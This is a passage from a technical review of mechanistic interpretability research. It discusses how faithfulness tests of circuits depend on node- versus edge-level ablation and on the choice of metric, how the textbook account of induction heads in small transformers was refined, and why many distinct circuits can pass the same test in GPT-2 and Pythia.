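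| Measure | logit difference | accuracy |

Neither test is stricter overall. Source-level evaluation lets a head work at positions where the explanation gives it no role. Wang and colleagues prevented this, but they kept every MLP block, whether or not their explanation had a use for it. The model still performed well when they removed any single block other than the first, but it couldn't do the task when they removed all the blocks after the first. So the score of 87% depends on MLP blocks whose role the explanation doesn't describe, as well as on unlisted connections between heads.

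Because of these differences, the Pythia results can't be used to estimate the original test's error on the IOI circuit. But they show that a test with this basic rule can give a nearly perfect score to a set of connections that mostly fails at the task.

### Why the gap has no fixed sign

Scoring by components (node-level evaluation) gave a higher result than scoring by connections in the copying task, but a lower one in the IOI task. Node-level evaluation keeps extra connections among the circuit's components, so the difference between the two scores is the effect of restoring those connections. Restoring them can raise or lower the score because connections can help or hinder the behaviour.

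How researchers obtained the connections probably matters. The copying core contains only the connections that ACDC selected for all five kinds of prompts. Many of the connections this excluded were useful, so restoring them raises the score. The IOI circuit was described by hand and includes two heads that oppose the right answer. Some of the connections it omits may provide the input that makes those heads do so, in which case restoring them lowers the score. None of the studies tested these explanations directly.

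The score also depends on how behaviour is measured. A logit difference can show that a circuit is too confident because it can always rise further, but accuracy can't show this if the model is already nearly always right. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so a circuit with 150% of the model's logit difference could have almost the same accuracy. If Miller and colleagues had measured accuracy, they might have seen little difference between the two tests. Some of the copying circuits might also have logit differences well above the model's, which their accuracy would not show.

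KL divergence avoids some of this trouble because it penalises a circuit for too much confidence as well as for too little. In the 410M model, the complete copying circuits keep 97.5% of the model's accuracy but have an average divergence of 0.32. If the full model were certain of the right word, a divergence of 0.32 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 73%. It would still be the circuit's most probable word, so the prompt would count as correct when measuring accuracy.

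### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a circuit by its connections if they specify it as a set of connections, and at particular token positions if they specify those. This is because a node-level test gives the same score to every circuit with the same components, whether the researcher drew the connections correctly, drew them at random or left them out. A good node-level score therefore can't support a claim about connections beyond what the list of components already implies.

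This matters because models reuse components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in which a language model evaluates text. For every pair of tasks, circuits of the same size overlapped substantially more in their components than in their connections. A node-level test would therefore miss much of what distinguishes these circuits.

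Node-level tests, which ablate the components outside the circuit, are still right when someone claims only that certain components are enough for a behaviour, whatever connections they use. Removing connections between the chosen components would test a different claim, about which connections are enough.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the edge-level score as the main result and treating the source-level score as an upper bound. Making the edge-level score the main result is sound for circuits that consist of connections. The source-level score is an upper bound for the copying cores, but not for the IOI circuit, whose edge-level score was higher. Even for accuracy, the source-level score can be lower if the extra connections favour wrong answers.

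A poor edge-level score does not by itself refute a circuit, because the score also depends on the ablation value and the measure. Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. In the IOI task, the model has to work out that the next word should be a name, and then which name. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to do both. A circuit that fails the zero-ablation test may still be a good explanation of how the model chooses between names.

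The choice of prompts to average over matters for the same reason. Averages over IOI prompts preserve the expectation of a name, which averages over ordinary text would not. Wang and colleagues chose three-name prompts because ordinary IOI prompts always repeat one name, and averaging over them would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect.

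Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six choices and found that no two studies made the same set of choices. These included the level of detail, the ablation value, the token positions, and whether to patch components, connections or complete routes.

Once a researcher has published a list of connections, a test of that claim should keep those connections and no others. The right ablation value is less clear, because it depends on which part of the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain, and researchers often leave that unstated. For the Docstring circuit, the edge-level result depends so strongly on the ablation value that it can't be used to tell whether the listed connections are right. The IOI result is harder to dismiss for this reason. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation there too, but when Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the difference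 was not statistically significant.

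## Can an explanation name the right heads and get their inputs wrong?

A poor edge-level score shows that an explanation has left something out, but not which input of which head is missing. Researchers have to patch each head's inputs separately to find it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, the best-known type of attention head. The usual explanation names the right heads, but the patching showed that those heads use much more information than it describes.

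### The textbook account of induction heads

An induction head continues text that repeats. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", it raises the probability of "bad", because "bad" came after "so" the first time. The IOI circuit uses induction heads in an unusual way, to point back to a repeated name.

The textbook account, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives, has two steps:

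1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "bad", it writes that the previous token was "so".
2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the second "so", looks for a position whose previous token was "so". It finds "bad", attends to it and copies it to the output.

This gives one claim for each of the induction head's three inputs. A direct path here is one that skips all the first-layer heads.

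| Input of the induction head | Paths that matter |
|---|---|
| Value, at "bad" | directly from the token "bad" |
| Query, at the second "so" | directly from that "so" |
| Key, at "bad" | from "bad" and earlier tokens, through the previous-token head |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. Two such heads can perform induction, but the heads in a trained model may also rely on other inputs.

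Ablating whole heads can't show whether an explanation gets their inputs right. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set left it at 4.40%. The paper takes this as confirmation that previous-token heads build the keys of induction heads. But accuracy was very low before ablation, and the result shows only that induction needs these heads. The result would be the same if the previous-token heads fed the induction heads' queries, or if the keys also needed information from elsewhere.

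### Scoring the account by its paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. From the heads' attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, that the model had not seen in training. For each text, they patched in values from another randomly chosen text along every path into the induction heads that was unimportant according to the explanation. They treeified the network so that they could do this without disturbing other paths.

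They measured behaviour by the model's loss at each token, which is lower the more probable the model made the token that actually came next. Their score is

proportion explained = 100% × (1 − average change in loss with the unimportant paths patched / average change in loss with all paths through the induction heads patched)

Both averages ignore the sign of the change, so an increase on one token can't cancel a decrease on another. Suppose the model has losses of 1 and 3 on two tokens. Patching everything that passes through the induction heads gives 3 and 2, an average change of 1.5. Patching only the paths that are unimportant according to an explanation gives 1.6 and 2.4, an average change of 0.6. The explanation's score is 1 − 0.6/1.5, or 60%. If we averaged the losses first, the score would be 100%, because the average loss is 2 both before and after patching the unimportant paths.

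Patching all paths through heads 1.5 and 1.6 changed the loss by 0.702 on average, roughly equivalent to doubling or halving the probability of the next token. When one input was restricted and the other two were left clean, the textbook account explained 64.1% of this effect for the value path, 48.7% for the query path and about 53% for the key paths. With all three restrictions applied together, it explained only 28.2%.

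The unexplained shares for the three inputs add up to about 134%, but the combined account leaves only 72% unexplained, so the three errors overlap. This makes sense for an attention head, because if the wrong query already makes it attend to the wrong token, an error in the value at the right token has less effect on its output.

### What the induction heads turned out to read

Testing whole components leaves every path between these heads intact, so it could not have shown what was missing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead added paths in three stages.

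The first addition was a second copy of the current token. Several first-layer heads attend partly from a token to itself, so they write a transformed version of that token into the residual stream. An induction head could have learned to read both versions. To test this for the query, the researchers computed it from a text with the real current token but unrelated tokens before it. The first-layer heads could then pass on the current token but nothing useful about its context. This raised the query's score from 48.7% to 72.6%, and a similar change raised the value's score from 64.1% to 86.2%. The score for the whole explanation rose to 48.6%.

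Ablating the first-layer heads would not have isolated this relay, because it would also have removed the information they carry from other tokens and their outputs to the logits and the six other second-layer heads.

The score for the key had risen only slightly, from about 53% to 55.8%. At this stage, its paths could start only from the token just before "bad", although they could pass through any first-layer head. The researchers suspected that earlier tokens mattered too. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but head 0.6 spreads its attention over several recent ones. They therefore let the key at "bad" depend on "missed you so", and the query at the second "so" depend on the same three words there. With these windows, the score for queries and keys together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the score for the whole account reached 55.2%. Three tokens was the shortest window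 that worked well.

The induction heads therefore match short phrases as well as single tokens. This is useful if a text contains both "so much" and "missed you so bad", because the longer match picks out the right continuation. The new paths run through the same heads as before. Even ablating heads at single token positions would not reveal these paths, because head 0.6 gathers information from several tokens and writes it at one position.

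#### A second habit in head 1.5

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching attribution to find what the explanation was still missing. They took one text, patched the supposedly unimportant paths with values from many other texts, and recorded the average change in loss at each token. This time they kept the sign of the change, which showed where the patched model did worse than the original and where it did better.

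One text, about the musician Jon Batiste, mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk" again. The patched model was worse at induction and so did better on "Jazz". But it was also worse at predicting repeats of "Newport" and of "Bat", the first part of "Batiste". Induction doesn't explain those worse predictions, because predicting that a name will come up again is different from predicting what follows it.

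The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they called parroting. Once a token has appeared, the head raises the predicted probability of that token appearing again, and it attends most to tokens that tend to recur, such as the names "Brazil" and "UFC". This requires the head's key at each position to contain information about the token there, but the textbook account allows only the previous-token head to supply the key. When the researchers added paths from each token to head 1.5's key at the same position, the score rose to 73.5%.

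| What the induction heads may read | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook paths only | 28.2% |
| The current token relayed by first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| A window of three tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| The token at each position, for head 1.5's key | 73.5% |

The last step again leaves the list of components unchanged. The explanation already connected the token to head 1.5 through the value, and the correction added a connection through the key.

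Results on different kinds of token fit the parroting explanation. Before the last step, the account explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46% on less common tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. These percentages seem to be for head 1.5 alone, because the effect to be explained averaged 0.432 over all tokens rather than 0.702.

#### An earlier test of the same account

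The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* had already tested the textbook account on the same kind of model, with the same three heads, using a related method called causal scrubbing. It looked only at predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction is especially useful after them. The account restored 35% of the performance lost when the induction heads received a different text. When each input was tested separately, it restored 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. Some of the researchers who had described induction heads roughly predicted the combined result, so they did not regard the simple account as complete.

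The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. The earlier study compares average losses, so opposite errors can cancel, and its selected tokens favour induction. But its refinements progressed similarly. Letting first-layer heads relay nearby tokens, with attention patterns taken from the other text, raised the score to 62%. A three-token window raised it to 76%.

The next improvement came from heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. At a later "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every "Democratic" so far. In the first layer, all these copies have the same content, so the head's output is much the same as if it had attended only to the current one. When these three heads and the previous-token head ran normally, the score rose to 91%. The researchers wanted a more specific account with a similar score, because specific claims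 allow harsher tests. They then tested the claim that the three heads feed the query as if they always attended to the current token, which scored 86%.

#### Limits of the score

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that their score measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. They give the example of a behaviour that identical components decide by majority vote. With five components, an explanation that lists only three would score 100%, since those three always decide the result. The 73.5% score therefore doesn't mean the researchers have found 73.5% of the paths the heads use.

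The score also applies only to the kind of text in the test. A path that contributes nothing on web pages, or a group of paths that cancel there, counts as unimportant but might matter on computer code. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so paths that just shift probability among the wrong tokens don't affect the score.

### Queries and keys in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to act on the Name Movers' queries, not their keys. Wang and colleagues tested the queries by path patching but excluded the keys by argument. When they patched the signals from all four S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is direct evidence for the query connection, but it doesn't show whether the keys also play a part.

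The structure of the model rules out the most obvious alternative. The S-Inhibition Heads act at the final "to", and attention can only carry information forwards through the text, so what they write there cannot reach the keys at "Mary" or "John". It can enter the key at "to", but that would only change how much a Name Mover attends to "to", not how it divides its remaining attention between the two names. The S-Inhibition Heads could only affect the names' keys through what they write at earlier positions.

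Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the claim without patching anything. They ran GPT-2 small once on each of 100 prompts, held its attention weights fixed, and traced credit backwards from the Name Movers. At each head, they split the credit equally among the query, key and value, then divided each share among earlier components according to how much each component had contributed to that input. For each kind of input, they ranked the earlier heads by credit and noted the position of the highest-ranked S-Inhibition Head.

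| Heads included in the ranking | S-Inhibition Heads among query inputs | S-Inhibition Heads among key inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All except the first layer | median rank 1, found in 100% of traces | median rank 10, found in 48% |
| All | median rank 3, found in 100% | median rank 21, found in 48% |

The ranking agrees with the claim that S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries. With the first layer left out, it also supports the guess that the keys hold little information about the task, because no class of heads in the circuit had a median rank better than 10 among the key inputs. With the first layer included, the Duplicate Token Heads had a median rank of 5 among the key inputs, but the same pattern appeared on three-name prompts, so it is weak evidence about the task. The method gives each input a fixed third of the credit, so it can't show whether the queries matter more than the keys.

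A large contribution may also have no causal importance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They think the first-layer heads act like a constant that the model adds on every prompt, and they checked this by comparing IOI prompts with three-name prompts. On the three-name prompts, S-Inhibition Head 8.6's share of the credit into the Name Movers fell from 1.46% to 0.60%, while first-layer head 0.8's share hardly changed (13.26% to 13.61%). This comparison reasonably justifies leaving first-layer heads out of the ranking, but it requires a matched prompt without the task. The original path patching is still the strongest evidence for the query claim, though the newer method also checks the keys, which the original study did not.

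#### The S-Inhibition Heads' own inputs

It is less clear which of their own inputs the S-Inhibition Heads depend on. Wang and colleagues found by path patching that values mattered most, keys mattered somewhat and queries had no significant direct effect. The two Duplicate Token Heads, 0.1 and 3.0, helped the right answer through the values but worked against it through the keys. Replacing everything that one of these heads sends to an S-Inhibition Head would therefore measure only the net effect. Chen and colleagues also found both routes. Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had median ranks of 1 and 2 among the S-Inhibition Heads' value inputs, and 4 and 5 among their key inputs.

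Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, reached a different result with a method that compares the three inputs. They computed each head's output for all eight combinations of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values. They then credited each input with its average effect over all the orders in which the three could change from corrupted to clean. This average, called a Shapley value, splits the credit between inputs that have an effect only together. If a head outputs 1 when its key and value are both clean, and 0 otherwise, the key and value each get a credit of 0.5.

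By this measure, the Name Movers depend mostly on their queries, which fits the IOI explanation, but the S-Inhibition Heads depend mostly on their keys. The second result is weak evidence against Wang and colleagues. Saurez and colleagues measured how far a head's output points towards the right name and away from the wrong one. S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting the Name Movers' attention, so this measure may miss most of what they do. Path patching measured their effect on the model's final answer, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues claim.

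### Recent cases in larger models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, also has induction heads. A test of their keys changed the account of what their queries match. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the textbook account, the query of a head at the second "Aunt" would match the key of a token that came after "Aunt".

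The researchers broke the residual stream down into features, which are directions that tend to stand for recognisable things, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because an attention score multiplies a query by a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × how well the head's weights match the two)

Other terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms showed that the heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

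The researchers then tested this by changing only the keys of selected heads, which help determine where the heads attend. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" but left it in the heads' values and in the input to every other component. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Ablating the heads entirely would probably also have stopped the repetition, but it would not have shown which feature their attention depended on.

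The textbook match still occurs in this model. In a similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found heads that matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary" and, separately, matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. The account of the previous-token heads also changed, because at "Sally" these heads matched a first name with a title before it. Their attention therefore depended on the content of the text and not just on which token came before. However, the analysis left out the effect of position, which might be important for such heads.

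The intervention is good evidence that the keys matter in this example, but the study covers only a few prompts and doesn't report how much the keys explain. The researchers also had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that those heads normally compensate.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that induction heads in the middle layers of the same model often match on something other than the token. In one poem, a head at "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream". Its query represented the vowel sound at the end of the line, and its key represented a line break after a similar sound. The head's values copied that line break, as in the textbook account, but the account was too narrow about its queries and keys. This evidence comes from breaking down the attention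 score, without intervening on the head's inputs.

An explanation can also name too few senders. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how a cue that points to one answer letter sways a model's answer. It describes "reader" heads, which attend to the cued letter, and "writer" heads, which attend mostly elsewhere but strongly affect the answer. To test whether the writers pass on signals only from the readers, the study intervened on three randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This reversed some of the swayed answers, but the effect shrank by about 70% when the writers were frozen. The writers therefore also pass on signals from other heads.

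## What if several different sets of connections pass the same test?

Edge-level evaluation can show that a set of connections is enough to produce a behaviour after the experimenter ablates all the others, but other sets may be enough too. If two very different circuits pass the same test, passing it can't establish that information normally flows through the model as either circuit describes.

### How redundancy produces alternatives

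Several different sets of connections can pass the same test when components take a majority vote, an example used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Suppose five identical components each have one connection to the output. Each sends +1, a vote for "Mary", on a clean IOI prompt and −1, a vote for "John", on the corrupted prompt. The output is the sum of the votes, which we can treat as the logit difference, and the model answers "Mary" if the sum is positive.

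With resample ablation, a circuit with any three of the five connections gives the right answer, because 3 − 2 = 1. It is also minimal, because ablating one more connection gives 2 − 3 = −1. There are ten ways to choose three connections from five, so ten minimal circuits pass, and some pairs share only one connection. A search that removes connections one at a time will keep whichever three it tests last. With 101 connections, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal circuits, and some pairs still share only one connection.

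The number of alternatives also depends on the test:

| What the circuit has to do | Smallest circuits that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Give the right answer under resample ablation | any three connections | 10 |
| Give the right answer under zero ablation | any one connection | 5 |
| Match the full model's logit difference under either ablation | all five connections | 1 |

Under zero ablation, the missing voters abstain instead of voting for "John", so one vote decides the answer. Matching the full model's sum of 5 is a stricter test that requires all five voters. But a stricter test wouldn't help if a later component passed on only the winner, as +1 or −1, because any majority would then produce exactly the same output as the full model.

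Alternative circuits can also compute the answer in different ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small logical network that outputs the second of its two inputs, x₂. One component can do this alone, and two others can do it only together. For instance, one component might copy x₂ while the other two compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Taking the XOR of those two values also gives x₂. The two circuits share no components, and neither contains anything unnecessary.

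In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork by itself. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they found about 536 consistent ways, on average, to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

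When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

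These counts overstate how many distinct explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues didn't require the circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may just be others in the set with extra connections added. They also required only that a circuit give the right answers, and ten circuits passed that kind of test in the voting example.

### Two IOI circuits with few shared connections

No one can check every circuit in GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for circuits that avoid each other's connections. They started from DiscoGP, a method that learns a mask over connections. It looks for a small circuit that does the task by itself and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty:

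overlap penalty = λ × (sum of the keep probabilities of connections in earlier circuits) / (number of connections in the model)

If two connections would work equally well, this penalty favours the one that no earlier circuit contains.

Each circuit was tested with everything outside it zero-ablated, and an answer counted as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one. Two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other datasets, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91.3% accurate.

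The components of the two IOI circuits overlapped by 64.2%. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, not in which components they contain. To assess this, we need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If one random set contains a fraction p of the model and another contains a fraction q, then

expected overlap = pq / (p + q − pq)

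| | Share of model in first circuit | Share in second circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 67.7% | 73.0% | 54% | 64.2% |
| Connections | 3.56% | 3.97% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

Most of the overlap in components therefore comes from the size of the circuits, since two sets this large must overlap by at least 41%. The circuits share only about 11% more components than chance predicts, but they share about twice as many connections as chance predicts (96, compared with an expected 46).

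The circuits clearly use different connections, but the evidence that they use the same components is weak, because each circuit includes about 70% of the model. The evidence is stronger on the Docstring task, where the components overlapped by 93.0%, compared with 79% expected by chance, while the connections overlapped by 11.0%. Even then, shared components don't imply a shared mechanism, since Li and Subramani found that component-level circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average.

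### A common core of three connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues then found 20 IOI circuits, using the overlap penalty each time. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. When the researchers ran the search 20 times without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

They take the small intersection as evidence that the circuits have no common core, but the 11 shared connections look like one, at least for this test. Those 11 solved more than 90% of the prompts by themselves. Random circuits of this size would also share far fewer connections. Three of them would have fewer than one in common on average, and 20 would almost certainly have none.

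From these 11, Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted a circuit of three connections that solved 86.7% of the prompts:

token input → first MLP block → value of head 10.7 → logits

Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which works against the right answer in the full model. It probably favors the right answer here because of zero ablation. Its queries and keys receive no information about the prompt, so it should attend equally to every position. It lowers the logits of the names it reads, and "John" occurs twice while "Mary" occurs once, so the logit for "John" should fall more. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without most of the steps that Wang and colleagues found. Checking the head's attention pattern within the circuit would test this explanation.

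Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This drop is hard to explain because the three connections form a chain, and removing one already breaks it.

When they excluded all three connections from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of IOI prompts. It did find good circuits after they separated the prompts by the order of the names, but this makes the task easier. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the name that comes first. A circuit can get these right by copying that name, without detecting that the other one is repeated. The result therefore doesn't show that a circuit can do the original task without the three connections.

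### The counting argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that alternative circuits should be common:

1. Assume that each connection makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into cells of width δ.
3. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell. Their effects on the logits then differ by at most δ.
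4. If a cell contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so at least two of them have few connections in common.
5. If a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the model's top two tokens, it gives the same answer as the model.

For example, ten connections contain 252 possible circuits of five connections each. If the sums for these circuits can fall into only 100 cells, at least one cell contains the sums for three or more circuits.

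This argument has two weaknesses. First, two circuits in the same cell match each other but could both be far from the full model, while the theorem assumes they are close to it. Second, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts, because the circuits have to match on every prompt. The proof gives each head and MLP block a single on–off switch, so GPT-2 small has 156 switches and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even with two cells per prompt, 156 prompts would create as many cells as there are circuits.

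The argument therefore makes alternatives plausible but doesn't guarantee them for a large set of IOI prompts. The circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found are better evidence.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues found alternative circuits incidentally, while studying whether Pythia models copy rare and common words differently. They collected three copying circuits for each of five groups of prompts in each model. Four groups each used words from one frequency range, and the fifth mixed the ranges.

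The circuits for different groups had different connections, but so did circuits for the same group. In the table, overlap is again the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a frequency group | Overlap between groups | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92.6% |
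| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.4% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97.0% |

Word frequency affects which connections ACDC selects, since the overlap is reliably higher within a group than between groups, but the difference is at most 3.2 percentage points. In the largest model, two runs of ACDC on rare words would differ almost as much as one run on rare words and one on common words, which would overlap by about 37%. A researcher who made only the second comparison might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

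The circuits also mostly work on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words got at least 91.8% of prompts with more common words right. Circuits for more common words did less well on prompts with rarer words, with accuracy as low as 71.7% in the 1.4B model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others.

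#### What the transfer efficiency measures

To calculate transfer efficiency, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, the connections shared by all five groups. They added connections from one group's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that group and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the same group

In the 1.4B model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own group and by 73.3 points on the others, giving 97.0%. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point.

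The added connections seem to include many that two, three or four groups share, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as specific to one group. The gains from adding them match the whole gap in edge-level accuracy between the core and a complete circuit, yet the same paper reports that connections found for only one group contribute almost nothing. It would be unsurprising if shared connections helped several groups. The high transfer efficiency is good evidence that the complete circuits are interchangeable, but weaker evidence about connections that appear in only one group's circuit.

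In the four larger models, a larger core of connections that appear for at least three of the five groups closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the complete circuits. Connections that appear for only one group are unstable, since about 90% of them occur in just one of that group's three samples.

#### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether models represent rare and common words in interchangeable ways. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from a second prompt, then checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time at the best layer. This rate differed by at most 0.4 points between pairs of prompts from the same frequency group and pairs from different groups.

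This test provides little evidence about which connections produced the answer. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model, where the model may already have copied the answer to the last position. The result shows that later layers can use the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but different connections could have carried it to that position.

#### A task with two known mechanisms

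To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token that followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised partner of the final token.

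In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers broke only the copying rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers broke only the memorised rule. The two rules therefore depended on different components in these six models.

ACDC circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, not far above the 14.1% expected from their sizes. Connections for one rule didn't help with the other (the average transfer efficiency was −6%). The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but mechanisms that share more components might be harder to distinguish.

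In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, circuits for different frequency groups again had different connections but transferred well, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. In one of the five models, circuits did reliably better on their own group, by 1.9 percentage points.

### Three interpretations

These results could mean that a model has many mechanisms for one task, that each search finds an arbitrary part of one redundant mechanism, or that circuits can pass the tests without reflecting how the model works. More than one of these could be true, but they have different consequences for explaining the model.

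#### Many mechanisms

Chen, Jin and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They argue that several mechanisms are active during normal operation, unlike the backups in self-repair, which respond to damage. But running a circuit with everything else ablated can't show what it contributes in the intact model.

Their removal test is also evidence against two independent mechanisms. When they removed the first IOI circuit from the full model, 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. If the second circuit could do the task independently, it should still have done so. Either it needed some of the 96 shared connections or the rest of the model interfered with it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the search was deliberately designed to favour circuits whose removal makes the model fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that showing a model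 has independent pathways would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give better evidence, in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, that a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. They made several versions of four tasks, such as IOI prompts with two or three people. Using three models, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. Four of those seven came from IOI.

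A transfer failure could also mean that the search missed connections that the second version needs. Rai and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 5% of connections with EAP-IG, which can produce poor circuits. The seven failures in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, but they are a small share of the pairs.

Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 for faithfulness on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

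#### Arbitrary samples from one mechanism

The frequency experiments fit the second interpretation better. For the same task and model, ACDC selected different connections from one sample of prompts to the next. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on another sample from the same frequency group, average accuracy stayed within 2% of its original value. We would expect this if ACDC were choosing different subsets of the same larger set of connections, each sufficient for the task.

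The choice of search method can affect the circuit found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, another way of estimating importance. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Comparing circuits from different methods therefore can't reliably show whether two tasks use the same mechanism.

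*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that one small transformer can contain several sets of connections that are each necessary and sufficient for the output. Each set intercepts the flow of information at a different place. Such sets can be successive stages of one mechanism, so finding several doesn't necessarily mean the model computes the answer in several ways.

#### Tests that accept too much

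Stricter tests remove some of the alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI several times. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's whole next-token distribution. They think the stricter test makes the method look more stable than it is, because matching the distribution also requires connections that have nothing to do with choosing a name. That concern is reasonable if the explanation is only about the choice of name, but the stricter test is more appropriate if the explanation is meant to cover how the model arrives at its actual output.

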